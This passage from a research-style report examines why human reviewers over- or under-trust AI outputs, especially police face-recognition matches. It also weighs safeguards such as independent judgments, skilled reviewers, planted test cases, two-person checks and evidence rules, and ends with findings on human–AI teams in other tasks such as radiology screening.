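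Reviewers' tendency to discount too little or too much has at least six possible explanations. They may be unable to see which outputs are wrong, or may neglect base rates (how common the thing they're looking for is). They may trust their own experience over a stated error rate. Errors may be too rare to keep reviewers alert, or reviewers may feel that the machine shares the responsibility. They may also give up on a system after seeing it err, even if it does better than they do.

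### How one reviewer makes both mistakes

A reviewer can discount right matches too much and wrong ones too little by following a single rule, such as rejecting every match that looks odd. Some right matches look odd because one photo is old or badly lit, and most wrong ones look convincing because the software picked them for their resemblance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 matches are wrong. If 20% of the right matches and 30% of the wrong ones look odd, the reviewer rejects 180 right matches and accepts 70 wrong ones, making 250 errors. Someone who accepted every match would make 100.

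People's confidence in their own answers can have the same effect. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and told them an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. They solved 37% alone and 50% after seeing the system's answers. When the system's answer differed from theirs, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of their adopting it by about 42%. He and colleagues suspect that their participants also overestimated their own skill. In a pilot, people who judged the loans without help got only 43% right.

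In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the system was right on six out of ten puzzles. People who also saw its written explanations agreed with 84% of its right answers but corrected only 16% of its wrong ones. They may have had little chance of doing better, since people without the system solved only about a quarter of the puzzles.

### Can reviewers see which outputs are wrong?

Reviewers who know an AI's error rate know how often it is wrong, but not which outputs are wrong. If this is the main problem, learning the rate should change how readily reviewers accept outputs without making them better at telling right from wrong. That is roughly what happened in the face-matching experiments. Information about each case should help more, but so far it has done so only sometimes.

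Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photos and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from the photos alone and from the specifications alone. The researchers expected this to help most when the two conclusions conflicted, but seeing conflicting conclusions made no difference, and people followed the advice more when the conclusions agreed. The researchers had chosen cars for which the advice was right 75% of the time whether the conclusions agreed or not, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right.

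Giving people a probability for each case can also fail to change what they do. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's original probabilities with calibrated ones, so that, for example, it rained on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 80%. In the study, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and 175 others decided on loans. Calibration cut the average error in the rain probabilities from about nine percentage points to less than one, but it did not noticeably change how much people trusted the model or how closely their decisions followed its probabilities.

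Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the numbers using prospect theory, a theory from behavioural economics. It holds that people treat a stated probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ measures how much they distort probabilities. With the researchers' value of 0.71, a 90% chance feels like about 79% and a 5% chance like about 11%. A reviewer who distorted probabilities in this way would discount strong matches too much and weak ones too little.

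To offset the distortion, the researchers showed some people probabilities that were more extreme than the true ones. Decisions then followed the probabilities significantly more closely than with calibration alone, but trust ratings did not change. The results suggest that people act on a probability for each case. They don't show that people made better decisions, and a reviewer who sees an exaggerated figure no longer knows the real chance of an error.

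Case-level information worked best in a study by Cohen and colleagues, who gave 80 people questions from a law school admission test. When people saw only the system's answer, they agreed with 63% of its right answers and corrected 28% of its wrong ones. When they also saw a written explanation from the system, those figures rose to 89% and 48%. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the explanation, perhaps because they could check each step of a verbal argument against the question.

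Difficulty spotting errors can't fully explain why people discount too little. In one face-matching experiment, people accepted wrong verdicts even on pairs that nearly everyone judges correctly without help.

### Do reviewers neglect base rates?

Many people ignore how common a condition is when they interpret a test. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that even physicians often mistake the share of cancers a scan detects for the chance that a positive result is right.

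Base-rate neglect could make people discount too little or too much. Suppose a system has a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and a reviewer always treats a match as 90% certain. If the person sought is present in one search in ten, a match is right only half the time, so the reviewer is too trusting. If they are present in nine searches in ten, a match is right almost 99% of the time, so the reviewer is too doubtful. When half the comparisons involve the right person, 90% is correct, so base-rate neglect can't explain the mistakes people made in face-matching experiments with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs.

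Von Felten and colleagues tested how this bias combines with a skewed AI system. In their experiment, 46 British adults diagnosed 120 fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. They knew that colds were the most common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. For half of the patients, the advice came from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. For the other half, it came from a model trained on nearly nine times as many dengue cases as colds and influenza combined, so it diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers selected cases so that each model was right half the time.

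| | Balanced model | Model skewed towards dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

People seem to have noticed a problem with the skewed model, and they rejected most of its advice, including the advice that was right. Yet its advice also drew them towards dengue, and over the session they became more likely to diagnose it even before they saw the advice.

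These results are compatible because a model that predicts dengue for most patients adds dengue diagnoses even if people follow it only occasionally. Von Felten and colleagues argue that people also came to associate vague symptoms with dengue, and that the model's bias and people's neglect of base rates reinforced each other.

The experiment is weaker evidence about base rates than it seems, because the patients came from a dataset with equal numbers of each disease. Someone who accounted for how rare dengue is would have rejected most of the skewed model's dengue diagnoses, and the researchers would have counted many of those rejections as mistakes. The 12% in the table may therefore partly reflect people who used base rates properly. However, the regression results imply that before seeing any advice, people diagnosed dengue in roughly a quarter of patients, which is far too often for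 a disease they knew to be very rare. They may have assumed that each of the three possible answers would be correct for some patients.

The experiment does show that people respond to more than overall accuracy. Both models were right half the time, but people treated their advice very differently because the models made different kinds of mistakes.

### Does experience outweigh a stated number?

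If experience outweighs a stated number, the number should influence people at first and matter less once they have seen the system perform. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested this with 1,994 people, who each made 40 predictions about whether speed daters would want to meet again. They could change each answer after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers told some people that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and gave others no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model. Halfway through, a screen showed each person their own score and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

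Before the screen appeared, people followed the model more when told it was 90% or 95% accurate. Those told 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the screen appeared, and 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model's score in the first half was either 100% or 55%. After a score of 100%, people followed the model more if its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%. After a score of 55%, the stated accuracy made no detectable difference. A third experiment compared stated accuracies of 90% and 50%, and this wider gap made a difference even after a score of 55%. Experience with a model therefore weakens the effect of its stated accuracy but doesn't always remove it.

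It can be reasonable to trust experience with a model over its stated accuracy. A model that is 90% accurate has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer of 20 predictions right, so a score of 80% is only weak evidence against the stated figure. Its chance of getting 11 or fewer right is less than 1 in 10,000, so people who disregarded the 90% figure after a score of 55% were probably right to do so.

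The loan experiment by He and colleagues fits this pattern. Participants who were told that the system was 75% accurate relied on it about as much as those who were given no figure. To test whether people had trouble understanding the percentage, the researchers gave a third group an analogy, such as "about as reliable as the five-day weather prediction". This group also relied on the system about as much as the others, and scored 48%, compared with 54% and 55% in the other groups. One participant objected that weather forecasts are usually wrong. Analogies also failed to help in a second experiment with 248 people, so confusion about percentages is unlikely to be the main reason that people ignore a stated accuracy.

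Later work partly supports the idea that experience matters. According to Nizri and colleagues, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that stated and observed accuracy both affected trust much more than the confidence score on each prediction did. But He and colleagues cite an earlier study of loan and pretrial decisions in which people did not adjust their reliance to the accuracy they had observed.

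### Giving up on a system that does better

Seeing a system's mistakes can also make people reject it when they should not. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real students had done. Some first saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each one. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

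Across the experiments, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

Yin and colleagues found almost the opposite in their first experiment. People in every group agreed with the model more after seeing its score, including those who had read it was 95% accurate and then learned it had scored 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model. An exploratory analysis suggests that people followed it more because it had done better than they had.

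The difference may lie in what people saw. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw each miss as it happened, while Yin and colleagues' participants saw only the model's total beside their own. Forecasts of a student's exact rank are also nearly always wrong by some amount, whereas a good identification system is usually exactly right, so its users would see far fewer errors. The choice also differed, because Dietvorst and colleagues made people accept or reject the model for ten forecasts at once. According to Yin and colleagues, later research by Dietvorst's team found that people relied on an algorithm more readily when they could adjust its forecasts slightly. No experiment described here varied these features one at a time.

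Frequent false alarms can also make people distrust a system, which is often called the cry-wolf effect. The police operators in Cardiff who dismissed nearly all of their face recognition alerts may be an example. Since it is right to dismiss most alerts when most are wrong, the operators discounted too much only if they rejected correct alerts that they could have recognised, and nobody checked who the people in the rejected alerts were. The effect may depend on whether people know why the alarms occur, since participants in the mine-detection study trusted the aid more after hearing its false alarm rate and the reason for it.

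### Rare errors and shared responsibility

When nearly every output is right, reviewers may stop looking carefully. They would then catch fewer errors, but so would an attentive reviewer who was trying to make as few mistakes as possible. Take a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2. If half of the matches are wrong, the best criterion is 0, and the reviewer accepts 16% of the wrong ones. If 5% are wrong, the best criterion is

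c = ln(0.05 / 0.95) / 2 ≈ −1.47,

and the reviewer accepts about 68% of the wrong ones without being any less attentive.

A lapse in attention would lower sensitivity, while a sensible adjustment would change only the criterion. In the face-matching experiments where few pairs showed different people, participants leaned towards "same" but did not perform significantly worse overall, which looks more like an adjustment. However, those sessions were short, and attention might lapse only after weeks of correct matches. Under either explanation, rare errors would lead people to discount too little, so the rarity of errors can't explain why people overrule accurate systems so often.

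Reviewers may also discount too little because they feel that the machine shares responsibility for the decision, and so check its work less carefully. None of the experiments described so far varied who was responsible, so the evidence is indirect. In the drone experiments, the robot told participants that the final decisions were theirs, yet they still usually gave way when it disagreed. Reminding people of their responsibility is therefore not enough to prevent them from giving way, although they might have done so more often without the reminder.

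Fear of blame could produce the same behaviour in people who feel fully responsible. Mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient when a radiologist had overruled an AI system that turned out to be right. A radiologist who expected this might follow the system to protect themselves. Police officers could have a similar motive, but the arrest records don't show whether they felt less responsible, feared blame or believed the match.

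### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would use an algorithm's real mistakes, drawn from a pool of several hundred so that the results did not depend on a few pairs of faces. One group would judge the pairs without seeing the algorithm's verdicts, to show which mistakes people can spot unaided. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to estimate people's acceptance of right and wrong advice by comparing those who see the advice with such a group. The other common method is to ask each person for an answer before showing the advice and then count how often they switch. This measures each person's response directly, but people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

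The researchers would then vary one thing at a time and measure sensitivity and criterion separately.

| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can't see which outputs are wrong | Whether the wrong matches are ones that people can spot unaided | People catch the visible errors and miss the others, whether or not they know the error rate |
| They neglect base rates | Whether they hear the false positive rate or the positive predictive value, when few matches are right | Only the positive predictive value makes them more cautious |
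| Experience outweighs a stated number | Whether they get feedback that contradicts the number | The number matters less after the feedback |
| Rare errors lower vigilance | Whether 50% or 5% of matches are wrong | Sensitivity is lower when 5% are wrong |
| Responsibility feels shared | Whether the record names only the reviewer or also the software as responsible | People catch more errors when only they are named |
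| Seeing errors puts people off | Whether they see each error or only a total score | They overrule more right matches after seeing each error |

For the vigilance test, the penalties would need to change along with the error rate. If 5% of matches are wrong, the penalty for accepting a wrong match should be 19 times the penalty for rejecting a right one. The best criterion would then be the same as when half the matches are wrong and both mistakes carry the same penalty. An attentive reviewer would have no reason to become more accepting, so a drop in the share of errors caught would point to a lapse in attention or a failure to respond to the penalties. Measuring sensitivity could distinguish the two.

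If each person reviewed 200 matches, those in the 5% condition would see only ten wrong ones, but a group of 300 would provide 3,000 responses to wrong matches, enough to detect fairly small differences. The vigilance test should also run for several weeks with people who review matches as part of their job.

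## Which safeguards make reviewers catch more wrong identifications?

Two safeguards have good experimental support: choosing people who are skilled at matching faces, and using a formula to combine their separate judgments with an algorithm's. Most other safeguards either make reviewers more reluctant to accept any match, or are plausible but untested on an algorithm's real mistakes. Limits on what police may do after a match can keep a wrong match from leading to an arrest, but they don't help anyone notice the error.

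### Judging the faces before seeing the answer

A reviewer who records a judgment before seeing the algorithm's answer has to look at the faces first. This safeguard isn't enough on its own, because participants in Hua and colleagues' study answered first and still abandoned many right answers after seeing a wrong one from the algorithm.

Studies outside face matching suggest that answering first mainly makes people more reluctant to accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people AI advice about meals. People followed wrong advice less often if they had to answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it than if they received it straight away with an explanation. They also disliked these designs more. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record provisional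 findings before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

The recorded answer is more useful if a disagreement sends the case to someone else. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the person and the system disagree on 289 if their errors are independent. A specialist who rechecked only those 289 could catch up to 58 of the system's 77 mistakes. If the person and the system tend to err on the same pairs, as in the second version of that example, they disagree on 227 pairs, and the specialist could catch only up to 27 of the mistakes.

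Hiding scores and shuffling candidate lists are also meant to keep the algorithm's output from influencing reviewers. Fingerprint examiners made more wrong identifications near the top of reordered lists, and random scores changed how similar faces looked to people. These results show that rank and score influence reviewers, but they don't show that reviewers catch more errors without them.

Shuffling can also slow reviewers down. If the right person is first on a list of 200 and a reviewer spends five seconds on each face, the reviewer reaches that person at once, but on a shuffled list it takes about eight minutes on average. Showing only the top ten, shuffled, would cut this to under half a minute, but the reviewer could miss a culprit who ranked lower. An agency could also withhold the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgment.

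Linear sequential unmasking applies the same idea to the whole case. Dror, Thompson and colleagues proposed it in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015). The examiner studies the crime scene sample and records its features before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner can make only limited changes to the record afterward and has to document them. The examiner never sees details that have no bearing on the comparison, such as a confession or a criminal record. Before opening Robert Dillon's photo, an officer using this method would have written down whether the footage was sharp enough to show a scar.

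What examiners are told or shown can change how they read a print, which is the problem sequential unmasking addresses. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports that five fingerprint examiners were each given a pair of prints they had matched years earlier in a real case, but were told it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Brandon Mayfield case. Three now said that the prints did not match, and one could not decide. Ulery and colleagues later found that in 90% of cases where examiners reported an identification, they had changed the features they marked on the crime scene print after seeing the suspect's print, though some of those changes may have been corrections. Neither study tested whether sequential unmasking reduces mistakes.

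Withholding case details from the examiner keeps evidence such as a suspect's lack of an alibi from being counted twice, once by the examiner and once by the detective. Suppose the odds that a suspect is guilty start at 1 to 100, the other evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, and an unbiased match has a ratio of 20. Together they raise the odds to 2 to 1, or a 67% probability of guilt. If the examiner has already allowed for the other evidence when reporting the strength of the match, and the detective then adds it again, the odds seem to be 20 to 1, or 95%. Withholding the details requires someone other than the examiner to manage the case information, which is hard for a small police force.

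### Choosing better reviewers

People differ greatly in how well they match faces. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) asked 184 people to rate 20 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale. The specialists had three months and could use their own tools. The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person rates a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

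| Group | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| 57 forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 staff trained in quicker face comparison | 0.87 |
| 13 "super-recognisers", people with unusual natural ability | 0.83 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | 0.96 |

An agency needs to test reviewers individually rather than select them by job title, preferably using the close lookalikes that its own software returns. Each group of face specialists had at least one member who did worse than the median student, and every group except the students had someone with a perfect score.

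Short training courses are a weak safeguard. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested 152 people who took one of four courses. Courses that lasted an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, although 93% of trainees believed they had improved. A three-day course produced small gains that varied between tests.

Skilled reviewers may lose much of their advantage if they see the algorithm's answer first. In Ng's experiment, professionals did not do significantly better than novices when the label was wrong. The case for choosing skilled reviewers is therefore strongest when they judge without seeing the algorithm's answer.

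The main cost is staff. British forces run about 25,000 searches a month. If each search took a specialist 15 minutes, the forces would need more than 40 full-time specialists.

### Combining separate judgments by formula

Phillips and colleagues also combined judgments after everyone had finished, so no examiner could see the algorithm's answers and copy its mistakes. They converted the algorithm's similarity scores to the scale of the human ratings and averaged the two for each pair. Combining the best algorithm with one examiner gave a median AUC of 1, higher than combining two examiners.

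This is strong evidence for combining independent judgments, though it is based on only 20 pairs of faces. The examiners and the algorithm were also about equally accurate, which made averaging especially effective. Averaging is less useful when one partner is much worse or when both make the same mistakes. If d₁ and d₂ are the sensitivities of the two partners, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and both use the same scale, the average of their ratings has a sensitivity of

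d′ = (d₁ + d₂) / √[2(1 + ρ)].

The table applies this to an algorithm with a d′ of 3. The last column assumes a neutral criterion of 0.

| Human partner | Correlation of errors | Combined d′ | Wrong matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.00 | 6.7% |
| Specialist, d′ = 2 | 0 | 3.54 | 3.8% |
| Specialist, d′ = 2 | 0.5 | 2.89 | 7.4% |
| Ordinary reviewer, d′ = 1 | 0 | 2.83 | 7.9% |

Giving the reviewer and the algorithm equal weight can therefore produce worse results than a good algorithm alone. A formula that gave the less accurate of the two less weight would avoid this, but it would require measuring how accurate each one is and how much their errors overlap. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar finding for noisy images. A person and an algorithm together were more accurate than either alone if the gap in their accuracy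 was small enough, and the acceptable gap depended on how closely their confidence was correlated.

Algorithms have improved since 2017, so on good photos an ordinary reviewer's judgment probably adds little to the average. It may count for more in search results, because the faces at the top of a list all have fairly high scores and the algorithm is less able to separate them.

Officers may dislike having a formula overrule them, and using one can make it unclear who is responsible for the result. The formula also scores only resemblance, so someone still has to consider an alibi separately.

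### Feedback and planted mistakes

In *Feedback training for facial image comparison* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues found that people matched new faces better after a period of being told whether each answer was right. But feedback can mislead people who see no errors while receiving it, as may have happened to one of Fysh and Bindemann's groups.

Police reviewers rarely find out whether they were right, so an agency would have to create cases with known answers. Airport security software does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A face recognition unit could run searches for volunteers who are not in the database and slip the resulting lookalikes into the normal work.

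Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, explain why this might help. People who searched simulated baggage missed many more targets when targets were rare. Their criterion for reporting a target had become stricter, while their sensitivity was unchanged. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept the criterion less strict when targets became rare again.

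When reviewers shift their criterion to reject more wrong matches, they also reject more right ones. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 tries to make as few errors as possible and sees 1,000 matches, of which ten are wrong. On average, they accept about nine of the ten and reject hardly any right matches. If the agency adds 90 planted mistakes and the reviewer adjusts to the higher share of wrong matches, they accept between five and six of the real wrong matches but reject about 16 right ones. This shift is worthwhile if accepting a wrong match would lead to an arrest, but not if rejecting a right one would let a killer go free.

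Planted mistakes also measure how well reviewers catch errors, which police records almost never show. If a unit catches 60 of 90 planted mistakes, its catch rate is about 67%, give or take ten points. According to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*, Fussey, Murray and criminologist Amy Stevens told a House of Lords committee that police should monitor how often officers disagree with the software's suggestion. That count would be much more informative if the police also knew which suggestions were wrong.

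Planted mistakes have to look like the software's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot the planted ones instead. Someone also has to remove each planted mistake before an officer acts on it. No experiment described here has tested this safeguard in police face searches.

### When a second reviewer is independent

A second reviewer who knows the first one's answer is not independent. Suppose two reviewers would each accept 30% of wrong matches on their own. If they judge separately and their errors are unrelated, both accept only 9%. If the second sees the first one's approval and accepts 80% of the wrong matches the first accepted, 24% get through. Requiring two approvals also means rejecting more right matches, even when the reviewers are independent. If each accepts 85% of right matches, both accept only about 72%.

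Working separately is necessary but may not be enough, because a close lookalike can fool both people.

Requiring several people to approve a match can also give false reassurance. Detroit police told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that after Robert Williams's arrest they adopted a face recognition policy with three independent sign-offs. The policy did not prevent Porcha Woodruff's arrest in February 2023, if it was in force by then. Supervisors who approve a file see the match and the reasons for it, but may never compare the faces.

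The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by searching a database. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a result unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This rule doesn't cover one-to-one checks, such as those at a passport gate. Article 14 also requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stay aware of automation bias.

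The word "separately" suggests that each person should make their own comparison, but the article doesn't explicitly bar the second from knowing the first one's answer. An agency that wanted an independent check would have to add that condition. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Article 26 still bars police from making a decision that legally harms someone if it is based solely on a search of recorded footage.

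The Act originally required Article 14 to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments then backed a new date of 2 December 2027. On that timetable, the rule has not yet produced any results to study.

The evidence that the requirement to be aware of automation bias helps reviewers catch errors is weak, since people still accepted many false labels after a similar warning from Fysh and Bindemann. Two comparisons are more promising, if they really are separate.

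### Evidence before an arrest

Detroit has some of the strictest American rules on what police may do with a match. They come from the city's settlement with Robert Williams in June 2024, under which it also paid him $300,000, as White reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) lists the main terms:

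- Police may not put someone in a lineup because of a match unless independent and reliable evidence also links that person to the crime.
- A match and a lineup identification together are never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence that establishes probable cause, and two supervisors must approve.
- The lineup must use a different photo from the one the software returned. Witnesses see one photo at a time, state how confident they are, and may not hear about the match.
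- Staff must record the quality of the search photo, and how many other photos of the suggested person were in the database but did not come up. If anyone is charged, the prosecutor receives these forms.

The first rule addresses a problem that the psychologist Margaret Kovera describes in the Royal Examiner's *Facial Recognition in Policing is Getting State-by-State Guardrails*. Searching millions of faces puts more innocent people in lineups, so more of the witnesses' identifications are wrong. Williams's lineup was even weaker. He was only the ninth-best match, and he was picked by a loss-prevention contractor who had not been at the scene. With no memory of the thief to draw on, the contractor made another face comparison, choosing the photo that looked most like the security footage.

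In the earlier made-up example with a lookalike, independent evidence would provide nearly all of the protection against a wrong identification. The witness's pick alone raised the chance that the match was right from 50% to only about 55%. If police first find independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, that chance rises to 91%, and the pick then raises it to 92%.

Reviewers can also catch a wrong match by checking whether the search returned the suspect's other photos. Suppose a suspect has five photos in the database and the search returned only one. Suppose also that each photo had an 80% chance of making the list if the suspect is the right person, and a 20% chance if the suspect is a lookalike. Exactly one photo would make the list less than 1% of the time for the right person and 41% of the time for a lookalike. These figures are invented and treat the photos as independent,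 which exaggerates the contrast, but the missing photos would still be a reason for doubt.

Showing witnesses photos one at a time has a mixed record. Steblay, Dysart and Wells (2011) reviewed 72 tests of the method and found that witnesses picked both innocent people and the culprit less often. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012) found that witnesses were no better at telling culprits from innocent people, and sometimes worse, than when they saw all the photos together. The method may work mostly by making witnesses more reluctant to choose.

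Detroit had tightened its rules before the settlement. In August 2023, after Woodruff's case became public, its police chief said that officers needed other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime", according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The settlement made its rules enforceable by a federal court for four years. It also requires an audit of cases since 2017 and notice to the prosecutor where a match, alone or with a lineup, was the only evidence for an arrest or warrant. The audit and notices could help innocent people who pleaded guilty and show how often police relied on matches alone, but not whether the new rules have prevented wrongful arrests.

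When a video is the only lead and police can't find independent evidence, the rules require them to leave the suspect alone, even if the match is right. Nobody can say how many guilty people the rules protect without knowing how many correct matches police fail to corroborate.

State laws are usually weaker. At the end of 2024, seven states (Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia and Washington) barred police from using a match as the sole basis for an arrest, according to *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025). Laperruque, who works for a digital rights group, points out that a match can still be the overwhelming reason for an arrest under these laws. Police need only add other evidence, which could be a lineup identification tainted by the match.

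Fifteen states had some law on police face recognition at that time. A year later, the Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counted 13 states and 23 localities with laws specifically on face recognition. The number of states may be lower only because the definitions differ, and neither total is the number of states that ban arrests based on a match alone.

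In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio after a face recognition match, on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

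At this stage, Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The ruling doesn't settle what happened, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but unlike a printed warning, it gives officers a personal reason to look for more evidence.

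According to the complaint, Florence's policy already treated matches only as leads. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers police a model policy under which face recognition alone does not establish probable cause. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

A judge who reviews a warrant application can stop a bad arrest only if the police disclose how they found the suspect. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued for Osorio if Kilmer had given a full account. *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a page by the NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, describes a brief in another case. According to the brief, an Ohio detective sought a search warrant after being warned that his face recognition result was only a lead. He told the judge only that police had "received an identification" from an intelligence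 centre, although the search had returned photos of several people.

Laperruque counts five states that require police or prosecutors to tell defendants about a face search. That helps a defence lawyer challenge the match later, but by then the defendant may have spent months in jail. Telling the judge before the arrest would take almost no extra work, because the warrant application could include the search photo, the candidate list and any evidence against the match.

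## What does this imply for human review of other AI judgments?

As in the face-matching experiments, people reviewing many other kinds of AI judgments usually do better with an accurate system's help than without it, but worse than the system would do alone. Telling reviewers the error rate is unlikely to change this unless they can also check individual outputs.

### Are people and AI better together?

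Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

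Adding a person made the results worse when the AI alone did better than people alone (g = −0.54), but when people alone did better, people and AI together outperformed either one (g = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study in which AI advice was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The face-matching experiments with accurate systems resemble the hotel review task.

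Combining people and AI reduced performance in tasks where people chose between set options (g = −0.27). It produced a small gain, which could be due to chance, in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

These figures measure overall performance, not how often people catch the AI's errors, which can matter more when those errors are costly.

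Evidence from more recent studies is mixed on whether the loss persists. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), for which the same three researchers had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work.

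People working with an AI sometimes do better than the AI alone, even when the AI is more accurate than they are. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. This suggests that they didn't simply copy the model's answers.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. They typically did 30 tasks in one session, without practice or feedback on whether they were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. When people got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback,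 they tended to do better (g = 0.3), but this estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and the true effect could be zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

### Radiologists working with AI

Trained radiologists, like volunteers who compare faces, sometimes follow wrong AI suggestions and discount correct ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The paper also cites a 2023 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that radiologists gave too little weight to correct AI predictions.

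Radiologists can do better when the AI changes how they divide the work. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose first results Lång and colleagues published in 2023, randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, then two radiologists read the scans with the highest risk score and one read the rest. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group. The false positive rate was the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

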